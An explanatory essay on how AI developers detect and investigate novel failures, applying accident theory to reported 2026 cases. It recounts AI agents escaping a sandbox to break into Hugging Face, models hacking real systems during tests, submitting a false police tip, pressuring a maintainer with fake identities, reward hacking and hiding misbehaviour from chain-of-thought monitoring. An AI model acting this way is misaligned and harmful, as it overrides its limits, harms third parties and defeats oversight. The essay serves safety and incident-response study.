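# How AI developers learn from unprecedented failures before formal safety practice exists

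## What is an unprecedented AI failure, and what is missing when one occurs?

An unprecedented AI failure is one for which the people who must deal with it have no definition, test or procedure, because its mechanism, scale or setting is new to them. Before releasing a model, developers can test only for faults that somebody has already imagined. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), these tests can miss behaviour that nobody built in, deliberate attacks, and uses that nobody planned for.

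When airlines and nuclear operators face a new kind of failure, they already have formal safety practice, meaning written definitions, thresholds, procedures, training and assigned authority that apply no matter who is on duty. AI developers have had little of this. They have had guidance on attacks against computers, such as the incident response publication that Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and cases in which the use or malfunction of the system itself causes harm, and asked participants whether the existing guidance was sufficient. NIST's answer, which MeriTalk quoted in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, was that response routines from conventional software "may fracture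 or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST set no deadlines for replacing these routines. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published ten practices for incidents that arise while developers train or test AI agents, but the National Law Review notes that all ten are voluntary.

American federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" since President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026, so an "SI incident" in an official American text is an AI incident. The order covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Researchers had long used the term only for hypothetical systems that surpass people at every task, and Tom's Hardware warned in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term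 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the change would cause confusion.

### How developers train and test models

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the parameters through training rather than by hand, first on existing text and then by reward. In reward training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program, a person or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and the two can differ. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of users who rate agreeable answers above correct ones, so that training on their ratings produces a model that flatters them. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing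 the task as intended.

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps towards a goal. The tools may include a web browser, a programming environment or a bank account. Ordinary program code, known as scaffolding, passes text between the model and its tools. Many models also write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and this text can be valuable evidence. When one of OpenAI's agents cheated in a test by skipping the checks on its code, its chain of thought contained the plan. But Ezell and colleagues also cite a finding that heavy penalties for such reasoning can produce models that hide the misbehaviour, so a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is, by itself, weak evidence that none occurred.

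Developers use evaluations to measure what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions. They usually run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems.

### Failure mode, incident, near miss, precursor

In an invented case, a company runs an agent that deletes old test files every night. In March, a server rejects the agent's request because the agent's access has expired. The agent searches the machine, finds an administrator's password in a settings file and submits it. The password expired a year ago, so the login fails, and the agent reports that it could not finish. In June, the agent does the same on another machine, where the password still works. That password also gives access to the live storage, and the agent deletes the records of four thousand customers.

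A failure mode is the distinct way in which a system goes wrong. Here, the agent uses credentials that it has found but was never issued when something blocks it. "Data loss" would be a poor name for this failure, because a fire or a typing error can also destroy data, and studying either would reveal nothing about this agent. Sidhu and colleagues find the same division among existing classification schemes, some of which sort incidents by cause and others by harm. They see no need to choose, since a database can record both. For preventing a repeat, though, the harm is the less useful label, because it leads people to improve backups without changing the agent.

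June's event was an incident, meaning that an AI system caused harm or broke a limit its operator had set. Monday's was a near miss, which could have become an incident but did not, and only an expiry date separated the two. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote of factories and hospitals in *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004) that which of the two occurs is often pure luck, so both deserve investigation. HSE also uses the term "undesired circumstance" for conditions that could lead to harm but have not yet done so, such as the readable password.

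The label for Monday's event is open to question. If the company had a rule against using credentials it had not issued, the agent broke a limit that night, and the event was an incident, though a harmless one. Other definitions differ. Many governments borrow definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires actual harm for an incident and classifies near misses as "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm. NIST and its partner agencies use the term "control incident" when an agent's uninstructed actions compromise even an implicit policy, and Monday's event might well qualify.

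A precursor is an earlier event or signal that came from the mechanism behind a later incident. Nobody could have been sure on Monday that the event was a precursor, because it became one only with the June incident. If the company had instead lost its records to a faulty disk, Monday's event would have remained a near miss. Usage of this term also varies. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the organisers of an American workshop limit it to events in the chain that leads to an accident, but acknowledge that others include changes in an organisation's culture. Corcoran, a contributor to the same volume, describes a precursor as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that rubber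 seals called O-rings had partly failed on several flights before one failed completely in 1986 and destroyed the craft.

### Three kinds of novelty

Some failures have a mechanism that nobody has described before. In one case that comes close, models hid their misbehaviour once training penalised them for reasoning about it. That failure requires a model that writes out its reasoning and a training process that scores the writing, and no older technology has either. It is hard to prove that a mechanism is new, because that means showing that nobody else has seen it.

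More often the mechanism is familiar, and its scale or setting is new. In 2024 a user gave an agent access to his computer, and the agent made system changes that left the machine unusable. Administrators have long known that a careless script with too many privileges can do such damage, but no person had written this one. OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025, which made its GPT-4o model markedly sycophantic, is another example. By 2023 researchers had described how user feedback can reward agreeable answers. OpenAI tentatively attributed the failure to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. Developers can use what is already known about a familiar mechanism, but a test that examines each change separately will miss an effect of the combination.

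Some failures are new only to the organisation that suffers them. Suppose another firm had caught an agent using a stray password a year earlier, written an internal memo and fixed the problem. For the company in the example, the June failure would still be unprecedented in practice, because it would have no definition, test or procedure for it. But preventing the failure would not have required foresight, which means predicting what no one has observed, because the other firm had already observed and understood the mechanism. Either the memo did not reach the people who needed it, or they did not connect its wording with their own system. That is a failure of communication, and it needs a different remedy from a lack of foresight. More imaginative testing may find a new mechanism, but it is a slow and expensive way to rediscover one that others already know.

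Organisations also fail after warnings, and such failures are not unprecedented for the people in charge, even if they shock everyone else. NASA's managers had seen debris strike the shuttle on many flights, and had recognised it as potentially serious, before foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged Columbia. HSE names the Clapham Junction rail crash and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise as British cases in which management did not recognise and act on earlier failings.

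### How AI differs from a machine with a parts list

Engineers designed the O-ring and specified its material, so investigators could compare what it did with what it was supposed to do. No part of a language model corresponds to "uses passwords that it finds". If a model has this tendency, it is spread across the parameters and resulted from training without anyone specifying it. This is why OpenAI, with full access to its own model and records, could offer only a hypothesis about the sycophantic update.

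The contrast has limits, because an agent's scaffolding, permissions and tools are ordinary software. In the invented case, a competent engineer could find the readable password in an afternoon. It would take far longer to establish why the model used it and whether it would do so again when faced with a different kind of obstacle.

Developers also keep changing the system under investigation. They may update a model within weeks, and they can change its behaviour without retraining by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every use. In May 2025, an edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. By the time an inquiry ends, the version that failed may be out of service, and someone has to check whether the findings hold for its successor.

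Investigators also cannot count on reproducing the failure. A model normally picks each next piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same input can give different results, and an agent makes many such draws in one task. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's workshop named this as an obstacle to forensic work. If an agent fails in one run out of 200, for example, an investigator who repeats the task 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 600 repetitions.

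### What formal safety practice supplies

Shared definitions come first, because everything else depends on them. Without a shared definition of the failure, the engineer on duty that Monday may log it as a storage error or not log it at all, and the colleague who meets the same behaviour in June has no term to search for. Organisations also need agreed definitions to count incidents consistently. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. Until developers agree on an answer, nobody can compare one firm's total with another's.

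A reporting threshold sets the point at which someone must report an event. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for the May workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from the formal notice that a qualifying event has taken place. If no one has decided what qualifies, people tend to judge events by the damage done, and events that did none go unreported. HSE tells employers to consider the possible consequences and the chance of a repeat. It adds that near misses are much easier to investigate than accidents, because witnesses speak more freely when no one has been hurt and no lawsuit is likely. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

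Procedures set out what to do in the first hours after an incident. HSE's procedures begin with making the area safe and preserving the scene. For an AI agent, the evidence to preserve is the logs, the chain of thought and the exact version of the model. Without a procedure, a conscientious engineer may destroy much of it by restarting the system to restore service. Keeping everything is also a problem, because the records may contain users' private information. Participants at NIST's workshop raised this conflict, which is better settled in advance than during an incident, when the person deciding may be tired.

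The organisation also needs people who know how to investigate. HSE says a team must have skills in gathering information, interviewing, evaluating and analysing, as well as knowledge of the work. An engineer may understand the agent thoroughly and still stop at the most obvious cause. For example, she deletes the password from the settings file on Monday's machine and closes the ticket, but the same password remains on the machine that fails in June. HSE would have her also ask why passwords were stored in such files at all, and it expects the answer to lie almost inevitably with management, planning or organisation.

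Someone on duty must also have the authority to stop work. According to MeriTalk, participants at the workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. If an engineer has to find a manager first, the agent keeps deleting in the meantime. Authority also matters at the end of an inquiry, and HSE calls it essential that the investigators' leader, or the person they report to, can act on their recommendations.

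An investigating body outside the company can compare cases from several developers and has no product to defend. Where none exists, the developer decides, with its lawyers' advice, whether to investigate, how far to go and what to publish. HSE argues that a thorough investigation shows a court that a company takes safety seriously. The National Law Review article advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege, the right to withhold certain documents from the other side in court. If a company uses that right to keep its account confidential, another developer with a similar agent and a password in a settings file can't learn from it.

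## How is a failure noticed when nobody has a category for it?

Failures that nobody has named usually leave traces before they do damage, and somebody usually sees a few of them. The British sociologist Barry Turner tried to explain why people so seldom act on these traces. For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he studied official reports on British accidents and found a common sequence. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions based on them. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict these beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them. This period ends when an event does so much damage that the old beliefs can no longer explain it.

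One of his main cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. The National Coal Board had detailed rules for dangers underground but no policy on the stability of its waste heaps. When a local official wrote about the danger to the school three years before the slide, no department was responsible for that hazard.

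Turner also described how people fail to connect such signals. Several people may each have part of the information, but none of them has a reason to spend effort combining it. Experts discount complaints from outsiders. A well-defined problem can also act as a decoy, because people deal with it competently but stop paying attention to a vaguer danger behind it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had noticed damage to the space shuttle's O-ring seals as early as 1981. They documented and analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly. They then treated each safe return as evidence that the next damage, sometimes worse, was acceptable too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, where "deviance" means a departure from what the design had predicted. By her account, the engineers and managers mostly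 followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk, so nobody felt they were doing anything wrong.

The people Turner describes lack a category for the warning sign, so they put it under some other heading or ignore it. The NASA engineers Vaughan describes had a category for seal damage and kept widening it. Written records can often show which of the two happened, since normalisation should leave a series of decisions that each tolerate a little more than the last. The remedies also differ. NASA's engineers needed a limit on seal damage that past success could not move, but a fixed limit can't help people who have not yet thought of the thing to be limited.

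### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents could get software packages from a shared server. The following sequence of main events is based on the dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

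| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time | How they classified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server, the first known case | Apparently nobody | No classification |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon find such notes | Apparently nobody | No classification |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server | An internal team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Unpublished |
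| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about network scanning | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the messages | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server fails after heavy agent activity | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control | A security incident on the server |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | Responders know of the break-in and the repairs | A vulnerability that they have closed |
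| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | No classification |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion, and OpenAI contacts it | Both companies know of the intrusion, but OpenAI does not know its source | For OpenAI, a possible risk to its own data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored | Both companies | An attack by OpenAI's own agents |

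The evidence for the early rows is weaker than the exact dates suggest, because everything before 7 July comes only from OpenAI's own account. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Turner's description fits the first five weeks well. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the package server, so they could leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw. It had also unintentionally given some agents in training runs impossible tasks, which depended on files they could not reach. One more file on a server full of files would hardly have alarmed anyone looking for hackers.

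The late May observation is harder to excuse by the lack of a category, because the internet access already broke a rule. OpenAI has not said which team saw it or whom that team told. On 5 July, about 40 days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the messages. People inside the company had the information, but it did not reach those leaders, which is Turner's problem of scattered pieces.

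On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using the server both to exchange messages and to get into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the decision to let the run continue among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. They may plausibly have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since a capable model would scan a network in a hacking test. In that case, they put an unfamiliar sign into a familiar category, "evaluation activity". Vaughan's account would require earlier decisions of the same sort, each accepting a little more, but the published record contains only this one.

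The response on 5 and 6 July looks like Turner's decoy. The responders took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the maker of the server software. This was competent computer security, but the responders treated the server as the problem and did not address the agents' tendency to look for another way whenever something blocked them. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board by a different method. Some of these agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and internet route were open, and repairing the server could not undo that training.

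If there was normalisation, it is more likely to be found in how developers handled reward hacking. OpenAI described reward hacking as a long-standing problem present in all current frontier models, and said it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had seen. It also admitted that developers sometimes want unintended shortcuts, which makes it difficult to decide during training which ones to allow. People who patch the same fault every week may well stop being surprised by it. When OpenAI later reviewed the training runs, it found that cheating and the probing of infrastructure had increased as training went on. But nobody has published evidence that staff knew of the increase and repeatedly accepted it, so normalisation remains a suspicion. The whole sequence, from the first file to the intrusion, also took only 82 days, while the O-ring decisions stretched over more than four years.

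The last stage shows that a wrong category can persist even after the damage is done. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that Hugging Face said publicly that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised a new alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Each company held only part of the evidence until 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials it had found. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and added that the name of OpenAI's server had turned up in its own investigation.

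### The release that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, even though the company already had a name for this failure. The new behaviour went beyond flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the blogger lennxa reproduces OpenAI's description, which includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

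OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced that the company was rolling back the update and listed remedies, such as training and system prompts that steer the model away from sycophancy. It also noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The programmer Simon Willison found this explanation "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality (Willison, 2025).

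In its second post, OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations, which are run before users see a model, generally looked good, and that the small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly told the hands-on testers to look for it, and no evaluation used in the release decision measured it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company launched anyway because of the favourable user results.

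So a company's researchers can have a category for a failure that the people who approve its releases lack. Turner's account needs this refinement to fit a large developer, where one group may have studied a failure for years while another approves the product using its own list of tests.

The A/B tests deserve more suspicion than the testers' vague remark. The update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI conceded in its second post, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, that the changes weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Users in the tests then approved of a model trained partly on user approval, as they ought to if the model was flattering them. A result that would look just as good with the fault present is no evidence that the fault is absent, however many users took part. The testers' impression could at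 least have been different if the fault had been absent.

How much weight a tester's impression should get depends on how often testers are right and how much harm a delay does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 updates in 100 have a serious fault that the measurements miss. If testers feel uneasy about 3 of these 5 and about 19 of the 95 sound ones, they will object to 22 updates. Blocking all 22 would be a mistake about six times out of seven, and is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about seven times as much harm as a delay. It may not be worthwhile for a small change in tone. Frequent false alarms also lead people to stop listening to the testers.

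Instead of blocking the release or ignoring the uneasy testers, somebody could have asked them for the conversations that bothered them, then checked whether the new model agreed with false or harmful statements more often than the old one. This might have taken only days, because the company had already discussed the fault. An unmeasured impression is therefore a good reason to build a measurement before the release, though by itself it is a poor reason for a permanent veto. The case for stopping is stronger when stopping does little harm and can be reversed. On 27 June 2026, stopping would have lost OpenAI some computing time and delayed a test result, and the responders had much stronger evidence than a feeling.

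### Searching old logs for a newly named failure

Once people can describe a failure, they can search for it. A developer writes a description of the behaviour, has a model flag possible matches in old transcripts, and gives these to human readers. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company reviewed 50 petabytes of data this way after the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*.

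Anthropic began a similar review of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July 2026, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and it urged other developers to check their own records. A fourth case turned up in August. SecurityWeek reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during a test in January 2026.

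The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had called an "unprecedented cyber incident", was new in that hundreds of agents worked together on an intrusion. But a model had already attacked a real organisation while taking a test, which the people responding in July did not know. The evidence had been in a competitor's transcripts for half a year, and the competitor did not know about it either.

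The mechanism also differed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, someone had misconfigured the test environment so that it was connected to the internet, so the Claude models had not broken out of anything. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later examined their behavior and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, which it called "biased reasoning", and would take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which it called "recklessness". The incident had looked like a network error, but it could now also be described as model behavior that people could look for in correctly configured tests.

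OpenAI found the Australian case during its review. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". He said there was no evidence that it had seen anyone's personal Medicare details. He was angrier about the notification, which was emailed to a public mailbox on 10 September.

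Those 84 days contain two separate delays. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it found the activity in mid-August. By that account, the company did not know for roughly the first eight weeks, then waited nearly four more to tell Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Further days passed on the Australian side, where staff read the email on 11 September and the agency informed the national cyber security authorities on the 15th. Lehane told reporters that some governments want a deep analysis and others "just want to know as soon as we know". A developer can satisfy both by sending a short warning first and the analysis later. The owner of a portal can check its logs and close a gap without knowing why an agent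 got in.

Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 concern smaller events, some of which nobody would have thought to report a year earlier. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or evaded the limits of its own browsing tool. The company judged their real-world impact minimal and described most of them as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives this definition, which would also cover the invented agent that took an administrator's password.

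In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August, and that the department processed none of them. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it found a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but did not expressly rule out submitting forms.

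The tip ended up in the site's spam and never reached an investigator, so the police had no reason to notice it. According to the police account in Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police the following week. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. For most of that delay, the developer again had the transcript but did not know what was in it.

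A further disclosure on 23 October revealed that, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The Associated Press reported that the model was very hard to steer away from the attack, even after being told it was dealing with real people.

By then the American guidance of 16 October had also given the failure an official name, "control incident", which applies whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like one. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Such definitions let two companies search their logs for roughly the same thing.

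A retrospective search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it believed had involved internet access, but missed a separate batch that contained the January case. The company noticed the gap only while collecting material for METR's investigation. It had chosen what to search based on its beliefs about which tests could reach the internet, and a mistaken belief of this kind had caused the incidents. Outsiders can sometimes find what a developer's search misses, because they look at different records. Transluce, a research lab, reported in September that agents had tried and failed to hack a Canadian government archive on 28 May and 9 June, although it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

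The searches also make the cases look like a sudden outbreak. Most became public between late July and October 2026 because companies had started looking, but the events go back to January. Nobody can tell from the disclosures alone whether the behaviour was becoming more common.

### Would anyone have seen it at the time?

All of these accounts begin with a known failure and work backwards, which is a serious weakness. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events, told some of them how things had turned out, and asked how likely each outcome had been. Those who knew an outcome rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the description they thought had mattered. For the same reason, a reader who knows about the intrusion of 11 July will see the file of 20 April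 as a warning.

Turner's method is open to this objection, since he relied on inquiries that started from a disaster. Any organisation probably has unexplained events in its files, but those that never had a disaster do not get an inquiry. Vaughan was more careful. She reconstructed what the engineers had known at each launch, and argued that signs which look glaring afterwards had reached them mixed with reassuring ones, or so often that they seemed routine. To judge OpenAI's decision to let the run continue, we would need to know how many other alerts its staff handled between May and July. If five others looked like the one of 27 June and led nowhere, the decision was poor. If five thousand did, it is much easier to understand, and the fault lies more with whoever designed the alerts.

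OpenAI has claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company improved its detection of this behaviour after studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect a different kind of failure. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitoring would raise.

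The objection applies most strongly to signs that broke no limit at the time, such as the first file. It applies much less to the forbidden internet access in May or the stepping stone into the network in June, because a sandbox exists to prevent both, and staff had identified both before anything happened to Hugging Face. One can call the decision of 27 June a mistake without knowing what happened afterwards.

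Developers could reduce the problem by writing down impressions and decisions before the outcome is known. If testers recorded how uneasy they felt about each update, including those that turned out well, a company would learn after a few dozen releases how often they are right, and could replace the invented numbers above with its own. On-call staff could also write a line or two on why they dismissed each alert. The reason for letting the run continue on 27 June is the only part of this history that a search of the agents' transcripts cannot recover.

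## How can investigators find the causes from a single case?

Investigators of an unprecedented failure usually have only one event to study, so they cannot compare it with similar ones. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that an organisation can learn more from a single event by examining it more fully. Besides the outcome, investigators can record how people made their decisions and what they expected to happen. They can also ask groups with different interests to interpret the same facts, since a security team and a research team will notice different things.

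The "or fewer" in the title refers to near-histories, which are outcomes that almost happened. March and his co-authors treated an outcome as one of many that the same conditions could have produced, so investigators should also study near-histories to learn what else those conditions can lead to. The attack on Hugging Face has at least two. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven agents that they ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but the shutdown can hardly have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know of one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents only on the 13th, so the damage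 might have been greater without this interruption. OpenAI also found that an agent had put its own software image in the package server's cache under a trusted image's name. No other workload appears to have loaded it, but any that did could have run the agent's code.

Interpretations of a single case can easily be wrong. March and his co-authors noted that a near-collision between aircraft is evidence of danger, but also evidence that pilots can avoid it. They distinguished a reliable interpretation, which people in the organisation share and keep to, from a valid one, which helps them predict and control what happens next. People can agree on a vivid story that doesn't help them predict anything. Extra detail does not solve this problem, because it also gives them more material for stories and does not add cases. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, but nearly all were copies of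 one model and they read one another's messages, so their behaviour is much closer to one observation than to 700.

### Chains, trees and controls

Root-cause analysis covers many methods. The simplest is to keep asking "why?" until an answer seems fundamental. Why could agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers? They had uploaded dataset files that exploited flaws in how the servers processed them. Why could they upload files? They had found users' credentials on the internet. Why could they reach the internet? They had exploited a flaw in OpenAI's package server. Why were they looking for such a flaw? Many had tasks they could not solve as intended.

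Each answer suggests a different remedy, and the method has no rule for where to stop. People tend to stop at a cause they know how to fix, as OpenAI's responders did with the package server. A single chain of causes also hides that several things had to go wrong together.

A fault tree shows which combinations of conditions could produce a failure. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. An analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through the conditions that could produce it. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins alternatives. The intrusion required four conditions, which an AND gate would join: a route to the internet, usable credentials, a flaw in Hugging Face's servers, and a run that nobody stopped. An OR gate below "a route to the internet" would have a branch for each way out of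 the sandbox.

Fault trees work best for parts that fail by chance. If the conditions under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply. With invented figures, three barriers that each fail once in 100 tests would all fail together once in a million. But the failures are not independent when agents search for a way past every barrier and share what they find. Closing one branch under an OR gate also reduces the risk by less than the calculated amount, because agents then look for a new route, as they did after OpenAI's repairs in July. Fault trees also contain only the branches that the analyst has thought of, and the flaw behind the new route was previously unknown.

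Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller can be a person, a department or a program that acts on a process, using feedback and a picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when controllers do not enforce the limits that keep the process safe, often because the feedback is missing or the picture is wrong. Investigators using her accident analysis method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), define the loss and draw the control structure. For each controller, they then ask what it was responsible for, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for faults that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication between departments.

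An investigator using CAST would try to explain the 27 June decision to let the run continue, rather than just calling it the cause. They would ask what the on-call staff believed the agents could do, whether anyone had told the staff about the forbidden internet access in May, and whether anyone was responsible for the agents' behaviour as well as for the servers.

The investigator would also examine training, because it shapes what agents do. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular "updated" time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. It used them to change the time and earned a reward. The training process received no feedback except that the task had succeeded.

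CAST suits this case best, because the people and the training process mattered as much as the broken server. But it takes a lot of work. Investigators need access to staff and to records of their decisions, and the analysis produces a long list of contributing causes in no particular order. A fault tree is quicker and still useful for checking the design of a sandbox, where engineers can list most of the connections.

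### Causes in and around an agent

These methods come from work on machines and the people who run them. Ezell and colleagues adapted research on human error in fields such as aviation to AI agents. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three classes. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the most immediate causes of the incident, but they arise from the system and its context.

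In one example, malicious text on a web page makes an agent send a user's private data to a third party. The page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter the agent's inputs is a system factor. The distinction is useful because different people can act on each factor. The developer can filter inputs, and whoever deploys the agent can block the page.

The framework only generates hypotheses. To test them, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. The following example shows how the framework might apply to the Hugging Face case.

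| Class | Possible cause | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles | Training transcripts, scores and access to the model |
| Contextual factor | Some tasks had no intended solution, and agents shared a package server | Task files, permissions and server logs |
| Cognitive error | Agents expected a check on their methods that OpenAI had not set up | Agents' transcripts, including chains of thought |

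The classes overlap. A badly designed reward is part of the system but also expresses the task, and Ezell and colleagues would put it in whichever class helps someone find a fix. The word "error" also doesn't quite fit some of what happened in July, because many agents wrote that the intrusion was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The aviation scheme the framework is modeled on, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has a separate heading for violations, when people knowingly break rules. Investigators of agents could use one too, provided they don't assume that an agent's written reasoning fully explains why it acted.

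### Six days at OpenAI

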